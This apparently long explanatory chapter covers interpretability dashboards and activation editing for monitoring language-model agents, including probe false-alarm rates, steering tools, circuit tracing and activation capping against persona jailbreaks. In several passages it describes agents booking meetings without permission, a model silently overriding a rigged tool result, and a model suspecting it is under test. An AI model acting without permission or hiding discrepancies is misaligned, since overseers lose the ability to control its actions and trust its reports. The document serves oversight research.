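A natural design for the booking run is a chart with one point per step, next to the transcript. The designer first has to decide which tokens each point represents. A step ends with a tool's result, but the model doesn't process that result until the harness calls it again. Ben's free hours are the result of step two, so the model computes their activations at the start of step three. The chart can assign these activations to step two, to match the transcript, or to step three, to match the computation, as long as it is consistent.

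To warn a user before the booking call, the tool could read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt at step three, when the model has processed both calendars but hasn't written anything. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) describe a chat interface from the MIT Media Lab that takes each score at the last token of the user's message, so the display can update before the model begins its reply. They decided against averaging over the whole conversation because that would give earlier messages a different weight from the one the model gives them.

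This is a drawback for an agent, because a reading from the start of step three can't reflect anything the model works out while it compares the two calendars in writing. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at the tokens before it. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A display that read only the last prompt token would have missed the reference to deception.

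If the display uses more than one token, it needs a rule for combining them. Here are two made-up steps of ten tokens each, with scores from the probe for acting without permission:

| Scores in the step | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the seventh token, 0.1 on the others | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 on every token | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The second step looks worse when the steps are compared by their last token or mean, but the first looks much worse when they are compared by their maximum. The mean suits a trait that is present throughout a step, such as politeness, but it can obscure a decision that the model makes within a few tokens.

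The maximum catches such moments but gives more false alarms on long steps. If each harmless token independently has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 5% for a harmless step of 50 tokens and 39% for one of 500. A tool that uses the maximum should therefore set a higher threshold for longer steps, or take the maximum over the same number of tokens each time.

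Sampling the same number of tokens from every transcript can miss a short relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was in a test. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them mentioned a test. In one scenario, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the rule flagged. They think this happened because the relevant passage was a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. If a suspicion appears on 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 has about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and use the results to compare conditions, not to measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

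A tool has little need to choose a single rule for summarizing a probe's scores. The scores take up so little space that the tool can keep them all, plot the mean for each step, and mark the token with the highest score.

Scaling matters once the chart has more than one trait. A raw score of 0.2 may be high for toxicity and ordinary for empathy. Karny and colleagues handle this by finding the extremes of each trait. They had Claude write system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that push a trait as far as possible in each direction, then simulated conversations with the user's messages in ten random orders. They then rescale each raw score *s* by

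$$\text{scaled}(s) = \begin{cases}\min(s/s_{\max},\,1) & s > 0\\ \min(s/s_{\min},\,1) & s \leq 0\end{cases}$$

where $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores in the simulations. If the highest scores were 0.8 for empathy and 0.4 for toxicity, a raw 0.2 would become 0.25 for empathy and 0.5 for toxicity. Because $s_{\min}$ is negative, a negative score also comes out between 0 and 1, and the interface displays it under the opposite label, such as "unempathetic".

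Equal scaled scores represent equal fractions of the most extreme values in the simulations, but they don't necessarily represent equally strong behaviour. Values beyond those extremes are cut off at 1, so the display shows the same score whether a value is slightly or far beyond them. An agent dashboard could instead use percentiles from ordinary runs, so that 0.99 would mean a score higher than on 99% of steps. This would make unusual steps easy to spot, but an unusual score can still be too small to matter.

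Finally, the user should be able to click a point and see the corresponding text. To allow this, the tool has to store the positions of each step's first and last tokens in the prompt that the harness actually sent. Clicking the high point at step three would then highlight the sentence where the model chooses Tuesday, and clicking that sentence would select the point.

Linked displays of this kind are older than language-model agents. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes Vizarel, a tool for inspecting agents that learn by trial and error, such as a program that balances a pendulum. Vizarel plots the agent's states, actions and rewards over time, and hovering over a moment shows a picture of the pendulum at that point. It can also plot the errors in the agent's predictions of future reward, so a researcher can go straight to the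 largest ones. Anyone can check the pendulum's state against the picture, because the state is just its angle and speed. A language model's activations have no such picture, so a display of them depends on a readout that may be wrong.

### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose a probe wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. In the four-step booking run, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. In a harmless run of 200 steps, the expected number of false alarms is 200 × 0.05 = 10, and the chance of at least one is

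$$1 - 0.95^{200} \approx 0.99996$$

This last figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. In practice they would probably cluster, for example when an oddly worded calendar entry stays in the prompt for fifty steps. The average would still be ten, but some runs would have none and others thirty or more.

If one of the 200 steps really is bad and the probe catches such steps 95% of the time, the user would see about 11 alarms, each with about a 9% chance of being real. The false alarm rate per step would have to fall to about 1 in 3,900 for the run to have only a 5% chance of any false alarm. A higher threshold lowers the false alarm rate but makes the probe miss more of the bad steps. Six probes, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce about 60 false alarms in the same run.

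Ten false alarms are a much bigger problem during the run than after it. After the run they are only a nuisance, because the user can click on each one and read the text around it. During the run, a user who has found the first nine alarms to be false may well not look at the tenth before the agent acts.

### The MIT Media Lab interface

Karny and colleagues describe their interface in enough detail to rebuild it. It runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tracks six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. They chose the first four because these matter to users' psychological safety, particularly with companion chatbots.

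For each trait, Claude wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 questions likely to bring the trait out. For empathy, for example, one prompt is an instruction to respond with compassion, and its partner is an instruction to stay detached and stick to facts. Llama answered every question under every prompt, giving 400 responses per trait. A second AI model removed responses that didn't show the intended trait. The researchers averaged the activations over each remaining response, then subtracted one side's average from the other's to get the trait's direction. The interface uses the projection score at layer 11.

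To validate the scores, the researchers had Claude write system prompts at ten levels of each trait, from 1 (the opposite of empathetic, for example) to 10 (as empathetic as possible), with ten prompts per level. They computed scores for 20 questions under each prompt and fitted a straight line between the requested levels and the scores. The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation for all six traits (R² ≥ 0.90). Three people, including one of the authors, also rated a sample of 60 system prompts without knowing the requested levels. Their ratings differed from those levels by about one point on average.

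The fit is impressive but probably somewhat inflated. The researchers picked layer 11 because it had the best average fit in this same test, and half of the 20 questions came from the set they had used to build the directions. More importantly, the test compares scores with how strongly the system prompt asks for a trait, not with how strongly the model's replies show it, which is what a user of the interface wants to know. The human ratings don't fill this gap, because the raters judged only the prompts. The gap also matters for the randomised study of the interface, which uses the scores as its standard of accuracy.

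Another test checked whether the scores change with the conversation. The researchers simulated conversations with messages designed to bring out each trait or its opposite. When the chatbot was an ordinary assistant, messages meant to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while messages meant to bring out its opposite lowered it by only 0.12. Messages meant to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by just 0.06. Either Llama is hard to make sycophantic or the score is not very sensitive to sycophancy. Until someone finds out which, a flat sycophancy line is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

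The current scores appear in a sunburst, a circular chart with a wedge for each of the 12 trait labels and longer wedges for higher scores. Opposites such as "toxic" and "respectful" face each other across the vertical axis, and an inner ring marks desirable traits in green, potentially harmful ones in red and matters of style in grey. The sunburst shows only one turn at a time, so a "drift panel" underneath plots one trait over the whole conversation. Each turn is a dot between the trait's two poles, with the newest at the bottom. Clicking a wedge switches the panel to that trait, and clicking a dot brings back the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to the matching message.

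Six scores change with every message, and a user can easily overlook the one that matters. After each turn, the interface therefore switches the drift panel to the trait that changed most and adds a line such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" below the user's message. The message, the dot and the wedge also pulse gently.

The cue has no minimum size, so something pulses after every turn, even if all six changes are noise. A run of 200 steps would produce 200 cues, which is far worse than the probe with a 5% error rate. The cue can also miss slow changes. If sycophancy rises by 0.05 per turn for ten turns while some other trait always moves by 0.1, sycophancy ends up 0.5 higher without ever triggering a cue. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their cues cover only the latest change and suggest describing longer trends. A simple fix would be to also compare each score with its value at the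 start of the run, and to show a cue only if the change is larger than the usual variation between turns.

As future work, they propose a version for monitoring agents on long tasks. It would need new traits, because measuring romanticness is of little use when an agent is booking meetings, and new directions for any model other than this Llama. It would also need to take a reading before each tool call, because the current interface takes one reading per user message and the user sends only one message in the booking task.

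### Notebooks and dashboards

The main alternative to a dashboard is a notebook, a document in which a researcher writes a few lines of code, runs them and sees the results below. *SDialog*, a toolkit by Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025), lets researchers inspect dialogue agents this way, including agents that call tools. The user creates an "inspector" for one layer and attaches it to an agent with a vertical bar (`|`). The inspector keeps the activations from each response, sorted by turn and token.

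SDialog's *Mechanistic Interpretability* page uses a direction for anger as its example. With the booking agent, a user could check for anger like this:

```python
inspector = Inspector(target="model.layers.15")
booking_agent = booking_agent | inspector
booking_agent("Find half an hour for Ana and Ben.")

a = inspector[-1][0].act      # last response, first token
score = (a @ anger) / (anger @ anger)
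```

The last line is the projection score again, which is meaningless unless the anger direction comes from the same model and layer. SDialog saves the conversation in a separate record, which can include tool calls, the model's name and the random seed, so a colleague has most of what she needs to repeat the run.

A notebook suits questions that nobody thought of beforehand. If the anger score is uninteresting, the user can change one line and look at the last token, another layer or a different direction. But someone who tries forty directions on one failed run will probably find one that peaks just before the failure. That may be a coincidence, so they should test it on new runs before believing it. A dashboard's designer makes these choices once, for every run. This makes runs comparable and lets people who don't write code use the tool, but a poor choice of token or scale affects every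 chart.

Many users will want both a viewer and a notebook, and they can often use the same readout in each. Neuronpedia, for example, offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models with up to 70 billion parameters. According to its *Jacobian Lens* page, people can explore the lenses on its website or load them into Anthropic's code library, which includes a viewer that runs on their own computer. A user could notice an odd word on the website and then use a notebook to check how often it appears across a hundred runs.

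In SDialog, changing the model's activations takes hardly more effort than reading them. Writing `inspector - anger` instead of `inspector` removes the anger direction from the activations while the agent works. The user of such a tool therefore decides whether it only shows the run or also changes it.

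## The view that users must be able to change what they see

If the score for "about to act without permission" is high before almost every unapproved booking, it can serve as a warning. But it may have nothing to do with why the agent books. A nearly full calendar might raise the score and separately make an immediate booking more likely. If a high score and an unapproved booking always occur together, observing more runs won't show whether one causes the other.

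Changing the activation can show whether the direction causes the unapproved bookings. The user saves the run at the start of step three, removes the direction in only half of the branches, and counts the unapproved bookings in each half. The calendar is the same in every branch, so a difference larger than chance must come from the edit. This is the main argument for letting users change what they see. Doctors run trials for the same reason, instead of just comparing people who happen to take a drug with people who don't.

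Removing a direction and adding one test different things. If removing it prevents the bookings, the agent's decision depended on it in these runs. If adding it to a harmless run causes an unapproved booking, the user learns that the direction can cause one, but not whether it caused the earlier bookings. Removing a direction can also change nothing even though the model normally uses it, because another part of the model may produce the same effect.

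Users also want to fix the errors they see. A user who sees at step two that the agent has misread Ben's free hours would like to correct this before the booking call. A message can do that too, but it stays in the model's prompt as an extra instruction for the rest of the run. If the agent then recovers, the user can't tell which part of the computation had gone wrong, because the message could have affected all of it.

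### Switching neurons on and off

*LM-Debugger* (2022) is an early web tool for editing GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It relies on the fact that a layer's MLP adds up contributions from thousands of units called neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + m_3 v_3 + \dots$$

Training fixes each neuron's vector *v*, while the number *m* depends on the current token. *LM-Debugger* translates each vector into the words it promotes, the same way the logit lens does.

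For each layer, the user sees the top words before and after the MLP's update, and the ten neurons that contribute most. With the prompt "This book is for", the top words in the early layers are about purpose, such as "example", and those in the later layers are about readers, such as "anyone" and "beginners". The user can switch any neuron off, which sets its *m* to zero, or on, which sets its *m* to that of the strongest neuron in the layer. GPT-2 then reruns the prompt with the change, which stays in place for every token it generates.

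Without any edit, GPT-2's top continuations of "My wife is working as a" are "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". The developers searched for neurons that promote words like "software" and "developer", and switched on two out of about 100,000. The top words became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". This small edit changed the output a lot, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 preferred "nurse", because the developers had picked neurons that push the output directly towards the words they wanted. To explain the original answer, they would have had to switch off neurons that were active when GPT-2 gave it.

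They also switched on five or six neurons at a time to make restaurant reviews positive or negative. This worked, but it made the writing worse. One review that began "Place was" continued with "good, good food, good staff, good people". An edit that stays on for every token can easily have this effect.

OpenAI's Transformer Debugger (2024) covered more parts of the model. As OpenAI describes it, the user asks why a small model produced one token rather than another, or why an attention head attends to a particular token. The tool identifies the contributing neurons, heads and autoencoder features, shows automatically generated explanations of what activates them, and traces the connections between them. The user can then intervene and see how the behaviour changes before writing any code. OpenAI demonstrated it on GPT-2 small with a well-known task in which the model must complete a sentence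 with the correct one of two names. Circuit-tracer now does much of this for larger models.

### Monitor and the 9.11 mistake

Transluce, a non-profit lab, released a set of tools in October 2024 that use AI to help people understand other AI systems. One of them, Monitor, is a chat window for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a display of the model's neurons beside it. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, far too many for people to label by hand. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained a model to write a description of every one, and found the descriptions about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics. Monitor groups active neurons with similar descriptions, and the user can suppress a group by describing it in ordinary words. (TalkTuner, another chat dashboard from 2024, instead gives users controls for the model's guesses about who they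 are.)

In Monitor's best-known demonstration, the user asks Llama which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, and Llama wrongly answers 9.11. The groups of neurons in the display include one related to the September 11 attacks and another related to Bible verses. Both suggest a possible cause of the error, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the user suppresses the neurons in these groups and has Llama answer again, it answers 9.8.

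The answer changed when the user suppressed these neurons, so they mattered to the answer on this prompt. A read-only display could not have established this. But the result doesn't show that Llama was treating the numbers as dates or verses.

One problem is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A neuron labeled "Bible verses" might also respond to section numbers or software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.8, and suppressing it removes all of these. The question also has only two plausible answers, so an edit that merely disturbed the comparison could produce the right one by chance.

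A user who commented on Transluce's launch letter reported a similar session. Asked how many *r*s are in "berry", Llama answered zero. Monitor showed groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. The user suppressed those neurons, and the model correctly answered two.

Rewording the question is an easy way to check either explanation without access to activations. If the abbreviation caused the counting mistake, asking how often the letter *r* occurs in "berry" should also fix it. If dates or verses caused the other mistake, asking about 9.8 and 9.11 metres should help. A correct answer wouldn't prove the explanation right, since new wording can help for many reasons, but if the model kept making the mistake, that would be some evidence against the explanation.

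### Replacing one word with another inside the model

InTraVisTo edits activations such as those in the residual stream instead of individual neurons. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) call it the only graphical tool that can modify a model's hidden states, though users of *LM-Debugger* and Monitor could already change a model's computation from a web page. The user sees a grid of top words, laid out like the one in the Jacobian lens viewer. In a second diagram, the widths of the bands show how much attention and the MLPs contribute at each layer. The user can replace the word in a cell and have the model generate the text again.

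The replacement is a small calculation. Let *h* be the activation, and let $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ be the directions for the two words, both scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h + (h \cdot e_{\text{old}})(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

The formula measures how much of the old word the activation contains, removes that amount, and adds the same amount of the new word. With *h* = (3, 1), $e_{\text{old}}$ = (1, 0) and $e_{\text{new}}$ = (0, 1), the result is (0, 4).

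Brunello and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B-Instruct after asking it to write 13843234 in reverse. The model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping an 8 and a 3. In the grid, the MLP in the fourth-last layer favoured "8" at the point where the model went wrong. They guessed that this correct signal had been too weak to reach the output, and replaced the "3" inside the model with an "8". The model then wrote 432348313, which has the correct eight digits followed by an extra 3.

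They think the extra digit appeared because the model would never have computed the injected vector at that layer, and the disturbance spread to later tokens through attention. The edit also doesn't confirm their explanation of the original mistake, because adding a strong enough "8" vector to a late layer will probably produce an 8 whatever caused the mistake. A better test would be to strengthen the MLP's own contribution and see whether the model then outputs 8.

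Viewers for the Jacobian lens now offer a similar edit with a better readout. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the user can see "spiders" in the lens and swap it for "ants". If the answer changes from eight legs to six, that is fairly good evidence that the model was using the animal to work out the number, because there is no obvious reason for the "ants" direction to promote the word "six" directly. The swap in *InTraVisTo* put the answer itself into the model, so it gave much less evidence of how the model works out its answer.

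The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a community tool for chatting with Qwen3.6-27B, has a "steer" button and a "swap" button. Steering adds a word's direction at every selected layer. Swapping exchanges the amounts of two words and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so an activation with 3 parts "spiders" and 1 part "ants" ends up with 1 part "spiders" and 3 parts "ants". Replacing "spiders" with "ants", as in the worked example, would leave no "spiders" and 4 parts "ants". Neuronpedia found that swaps in smaller models often went too far, and that selecting fewer layers gave the desired result.

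### Editing a graph of the model's computation

The most developed of these tools is circuit-tracer, an open-source library that Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced with an interface on Neuronpedia. It works with features instead of neurons, because a feature is more likely to represent a single concept, and it shows how features affect one another.

The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, so their features approximate what the MLP does. For one prompt, the software finds the active features and calculates how much each one directly contributes to every later feature and to the most likely next tokens. Attention would normally make this calculation very complicated. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that the method holds the attention patterns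 and the rescaling steps at their values from the original run, which makes each contribution a simple term in a sum. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as an unexplained "error" node.

In the browser, the user sees a graph that leads from the words of the prompt, through features, to the predicted next word. Clicking a feature shows the passages where it is most active and the nodes most strongly connected to it. The user can also pin, name and group features. To make an edit, the user chooses a layer, a token position, a feature and a new value. The model then recomputes, and the library returns the new next-token scores and feature values. It doesn't return a new graph, so the user has to run the trace again to see how the features connect after the edit.

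Hanna and colleagues demonstrate this with Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and a sentence asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph contained a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". If the model really finds the state first and then its capital, changing the state should change the capital. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probabilities for the next word changed as follows:

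| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| "Sacramento" | below 0.036 | 0.303 |
| "San" | below 0.036 | 0.112 |
| "not" | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| "the" | 0.053 | 0.041 |

This is better evidence than the software jobs in *LM-Debugger*. Features that only promoted the word "California" would have made the model write "California". It wrote the capital instead, so later parts of the model must have used the state to look up a city. But the edit was very strong. Transcoder features are never negative, so multiplying them by −4 gives them values they never have in a normal run. The result shows that the model can turn a state into its capital at these layers, but leaves some doubt about how much the model relied on this process when it originally wrote "Austin".

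Neuronpedia's users couldn't make such edits in the graph itself until August 2025. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes two edits to the same Dallas example. Suppressing the group for "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the group for "Texas" made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Each edit therefore removed one step and left the other working. Lin says this "doesn't prove" the proposed circuit but is strong evidence for it, which seems right.

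An edit can also stay active while the model writes. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma the start of a Spanish sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model continued in Spanish with basketball in the NBA. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value, it switched to English and wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed as intended, but Jordan never played for the Celtics. One sampled sentence isn't enough to tell whether the edit caused the false claim or the model would sometimes have made it anyway.

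The tool has spread quickly. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025. The early interface worked only with Gemma 2 2B. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the library now works with any model in Hugging Face Transformers if someone writes a short mapping for it. Someone also has to train the transcoders, which takes much more work.

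People who don't need a graph can use Neuronpedia's separate steering page. They can search more than 50 million features and vectors by description, or enter text to see which features respond to it. They then choose a strength and compare the model's output with and without steering. They can also set the random seed. Using the same seed for both outputs removes some of the random variation from the comparison, but only until the first word that differs, because after that the model is continuing two different texts.

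### Editing an agent in a maze

None of these examples involves an agent, but an early experiment outside language models does. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that receives a picture of a maze at each step and picks one of five actions, such as moving left or staying put. During training, the goal was a piece of cheese, always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

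About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers in all. The researchers found 11 grids with high values where the cheese was. In one of these, they changed only one number, setting it to 5.5. The agent often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the path to the top-right corner, and for some places it didn't work at all.

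Mini and colleagues measured the effect by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct path to a target. Averaged over all targets in mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the result was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At a probability of 0.647 per move, the agent would complete ten moves without a detour only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still reach the target by a longer route. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

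They also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector at every step made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. A steering slider from "less" to "more" would therefore have been misleading for both vectors.

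The maze is a much easier setting than a language-model agent's run. The network gets a new picture at each step and has no key-value cache, so when the researchers stop editing, the only lasting change is to the agent's position. Anyone can also see where the agent is going.

### When an edit works for the wrong reason

The main objection to drawing conclusions from edits is that an edit can have the expected effect for reasons that have little to do with its label. In the maze experiment, Mini and colleagues describe the 11 grids as representing one of the network's goals. But editing the grids would also redirect the agent if they only recorded where the cheese is and the goal of reaching it were stored somewhere else. Their finding that subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese fits this explanation at least as well. The difference matters a lot to someone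 who wants to know what the agent is trying to do, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to redirect it.

The usual reply is that researchers can test an explanation with control edits, which should have no effect if the explanation is right. To test whether the grids track the cheese's location, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in all 11 grids with values from a different maze. The most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So most of the effect comes from location, but the grids also contain something else that affects the agent.

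The user can run a similar check in the 9.11 case by asking Llama whether 9.11 or 9.1 is larger. The number 9.11 comes after 9.1 as a date, a verse or a decimal, so if suppressing the neurons removes a confusion with dates or verses, Llama should still answer 9.11. If it now answers 9.1, she has only found a way to make it choose the shorter number. She should also reverse the order of the two numbers, in case the edit makes Llama choose whichever comes first.

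Suppose she also suppresses 20 other groups of neurons, each matched to the labelled group in size and activity, and the answer stays wrong every time. If the labelled group were no different from the others, the chance that suppressing it alone would correct the answer would be at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. If suppressing several of the other groups also corrects the answer, the label doesn't explain the correction.

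Random directions, which many researchers use as the control when they steer, are a fairly weak test. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, the cosine between a random direction and any particular direction that the later layers use is typically about 1/64, where 1 would mean the two are identical. Adding a random direction may therefore have little effect on the later layers, and almost any meaningful direction would look better by comparison. A direction for an unrelated concept, added at the same strength, is a tougher control. If "Bible verses" and "French cooking" both fix the comparison, the user learns that the fix may not be specific to "Bible verses", which a random direction would probably not have shown.

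I expect most edits made by clicking around in a dashboard to lack matched controls, because each control takes extra work and a first success easily convinces people. A tool could help by running a matched control automatically and showing its result next to the result of the user's edit.

### What is missing for a run of many steps

Most of these tools were built for one prompt and one answer. A circuit graph explains a single next-token prediction, but the booking call at step three is dozens of tokens long and depends on a comparison the model wrote out earlier. The user would have to guess which token contains the decision and trace that one.

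The graphs also grow quickly with prompt length. The number of active features grows in proportion to the length, and the number of possible connections grows with its square. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, Lin gave a limit of 64 tokens per prompt. A booking run of 2,000 tokens would have about 31 times as many active features as a prompt at that limit, and nearly 1,000 times as many possible connections. Faster software has since let Lin raise the token limits, but it doesn't make a graph of that size easier to read.

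To compare the two calendars, the model has to use attention to retrieve Ana's hours from step one and Ben's from step two. The standard graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it also can't explain why the model attended to one calendar entry and missed another. A newer kind of graph includes attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced it for Qwen3-1.7B, which is currently a very small model to use as an agent.

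Before editing, the user has to find a feature worth editing among thousands of readings. Anthropic narrowed these down in its work on Claude Opus 4.6 by comparing prompts that differed in the behaviour of interest. The booking agent's user could likewise compare two versions of the task, one in which Ben has allowed the agent to book and one in which he hasn't.

She then has to decide how long the edit should last. *LM-Debugger* keeps an edit on for the whole text, and the maze researchers kept theirs on for the whole episode. In an agent's run, an edit that makes the model ask for permission is useful before the booking call but a nuisance afterwards, when the agent might ask again before sending its closing message. An edit may also become out of date during the run, because what the model represents can change. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the maze work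 to agents that collect several targets, and finds that activations marking areas of interest change as the agent collects them.

The *Jacobian Lens Playground* is probably the closest thing to a suitable interface. Its user can view readouts from the whole conversation, make an edit, then apply it to the next message or regenerate the last turn. Regenerating the turn creates a simple branch. For an agent, the tool would also have to restore the calendar and other outside state, clear any steered entries from the key-value cache, and record which tokens and layers each edit affected. Google DeepMind hopes researchers will use *Gemma Scope 2*, its large collection of features for the Gemma 3 models, to "audit and debug AI agents", but the features themselves don't provide any of these functions.

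Finally, one branch with the edit and one without it are rarely enough to show whether the edit had an effect. In the earlier example, steering raises the probability that the agent asks before booking from 0.05 to 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the user needs about 75 branches with the edit and 75 without. Adding a matched control edit brings the total to about 225. That is too many to run by hand, so even a user who chooses every edit herself needs software to create the branches, run them and check the calendar after each one.

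## The view that software should do the watching and intervening

If testing a single edit takes 225 branches, software will have to do most of the testing. Some people would go further and let the software decide what to look at and when to intervene.

Their case is mostly about speed and volume. If an agent writes 50 tokens a second, a step of 300 tokens takes six seconds, and the tool call follows immediately. Few people could read the step in that time, let alone a lens display of it. The harness could wait for approval before every call, but doing so over 200 steps would remove much of the reason for using an agent. In the 32-layer model described earlier, the same step produces about 39 million activation values. Software can score every token as the model writes it and respond to the tenth alarm in the same way as the first.

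Expertise is also scarce. Goodfire's researchers expect people will soon be able to "predictably spend compute" to make models easier to interpret, and in *You and Your Research Agent* they give AI agents a major role in that work.

The software could be a fixed rule that changes activations during a run without human involvement, or an AI investigator that uses the tools and reports to a person.

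### Activation capping

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented fixed rule. Language models can play many characters, and developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant. The researchers looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how far the model has drifted from this character, so that software could limit the drift.

The researchers listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. For each role, the model gave 1,200 answers, responding to 240 questions under five different system prompts. Another model judged whether each answer fully played the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that passed, then did the same for answers in which the model behaved normally. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is the normal average minus the average for the fully played roles. A high score along the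 axis means the model is behaving normally.

The rule, called activation capping, changes an activation *h* only if its score is too low:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold. Although the rule is called a cap, it keeps an activation's score along *v* from falling below τ. If *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2, the activation (3, 1) scores 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Since 2.6 − 2 is positive, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The activation (1, 0.5) scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the minimum is −1 and the rule adds one copy of *v*, giving (1.6, 1.3), which scores 2.

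Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of scores in their collection of role-playing and normal answers. This is also roughly the average score of the model's normal answers, so the rule probably makes small adjustments to a large share of ordinary replies, not just to extreme ones. Capping one layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, at every token.

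The researchers tested capping on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers by having the model adopt a harmful persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The models gave harmful answers to the same kinds of question at most 4.5% of the time without a jailbreak.

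The researchers also tested instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They found no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved the scores. They chose the best setting using these same benchmarks and jailbreaks, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse. None of the four benchmarks tests role-play or fiction, where a rule that keeps the model in its assistant character seems most likely to do harm.

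A low score is only a rough sign of danger. Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between how far a role had moved the model from the assistant and how often the model answered a harmful question in the next turn. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, so the cap would pull the model back from both, even though it gives more harmful answers as the demon.

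The threshold also depends on the data used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text don't transfer to other languages. If normal replies in another language score below the English threshold, the rule will raise their scores even though nothing is wrong.

The bigger problem for the booking agent is that the axis measures the wrong thing. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the assistant persona when users wanted help with code or writing, and drifted from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model about its own awareness. A request to book a meeting is much more like a request for help with code or writing. The agent could book without permission while behaving exactly like an eager assistant, and the cap would do nothing. Preventing this would require a different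 direction, with its own threshold and tests.

### Conditional steering

Lu and colleagues call capping a form of conditional steering. In the more general method, software adds a vector only when a detector fires:

$$a' = \begin{cases} a + \alpha v & \text{if the detector's score passes a threshold} \\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Capping uses the same direction to detect a problem and to correct it, and the correction equals the shortfall. A conditional rule with a fixed α adds the same amount whenever it applies. The table compares a cap at 2 with a rule that adds one copy of *v* to any activation that scores below 2.

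| Score before | After capping | After conditional steering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The conditional rule corrects too much when the activation is just below the threshold and too little when it is far below. Capping avoids both problems, so it is the gentler choice when the detector and the correction can use the same direction.

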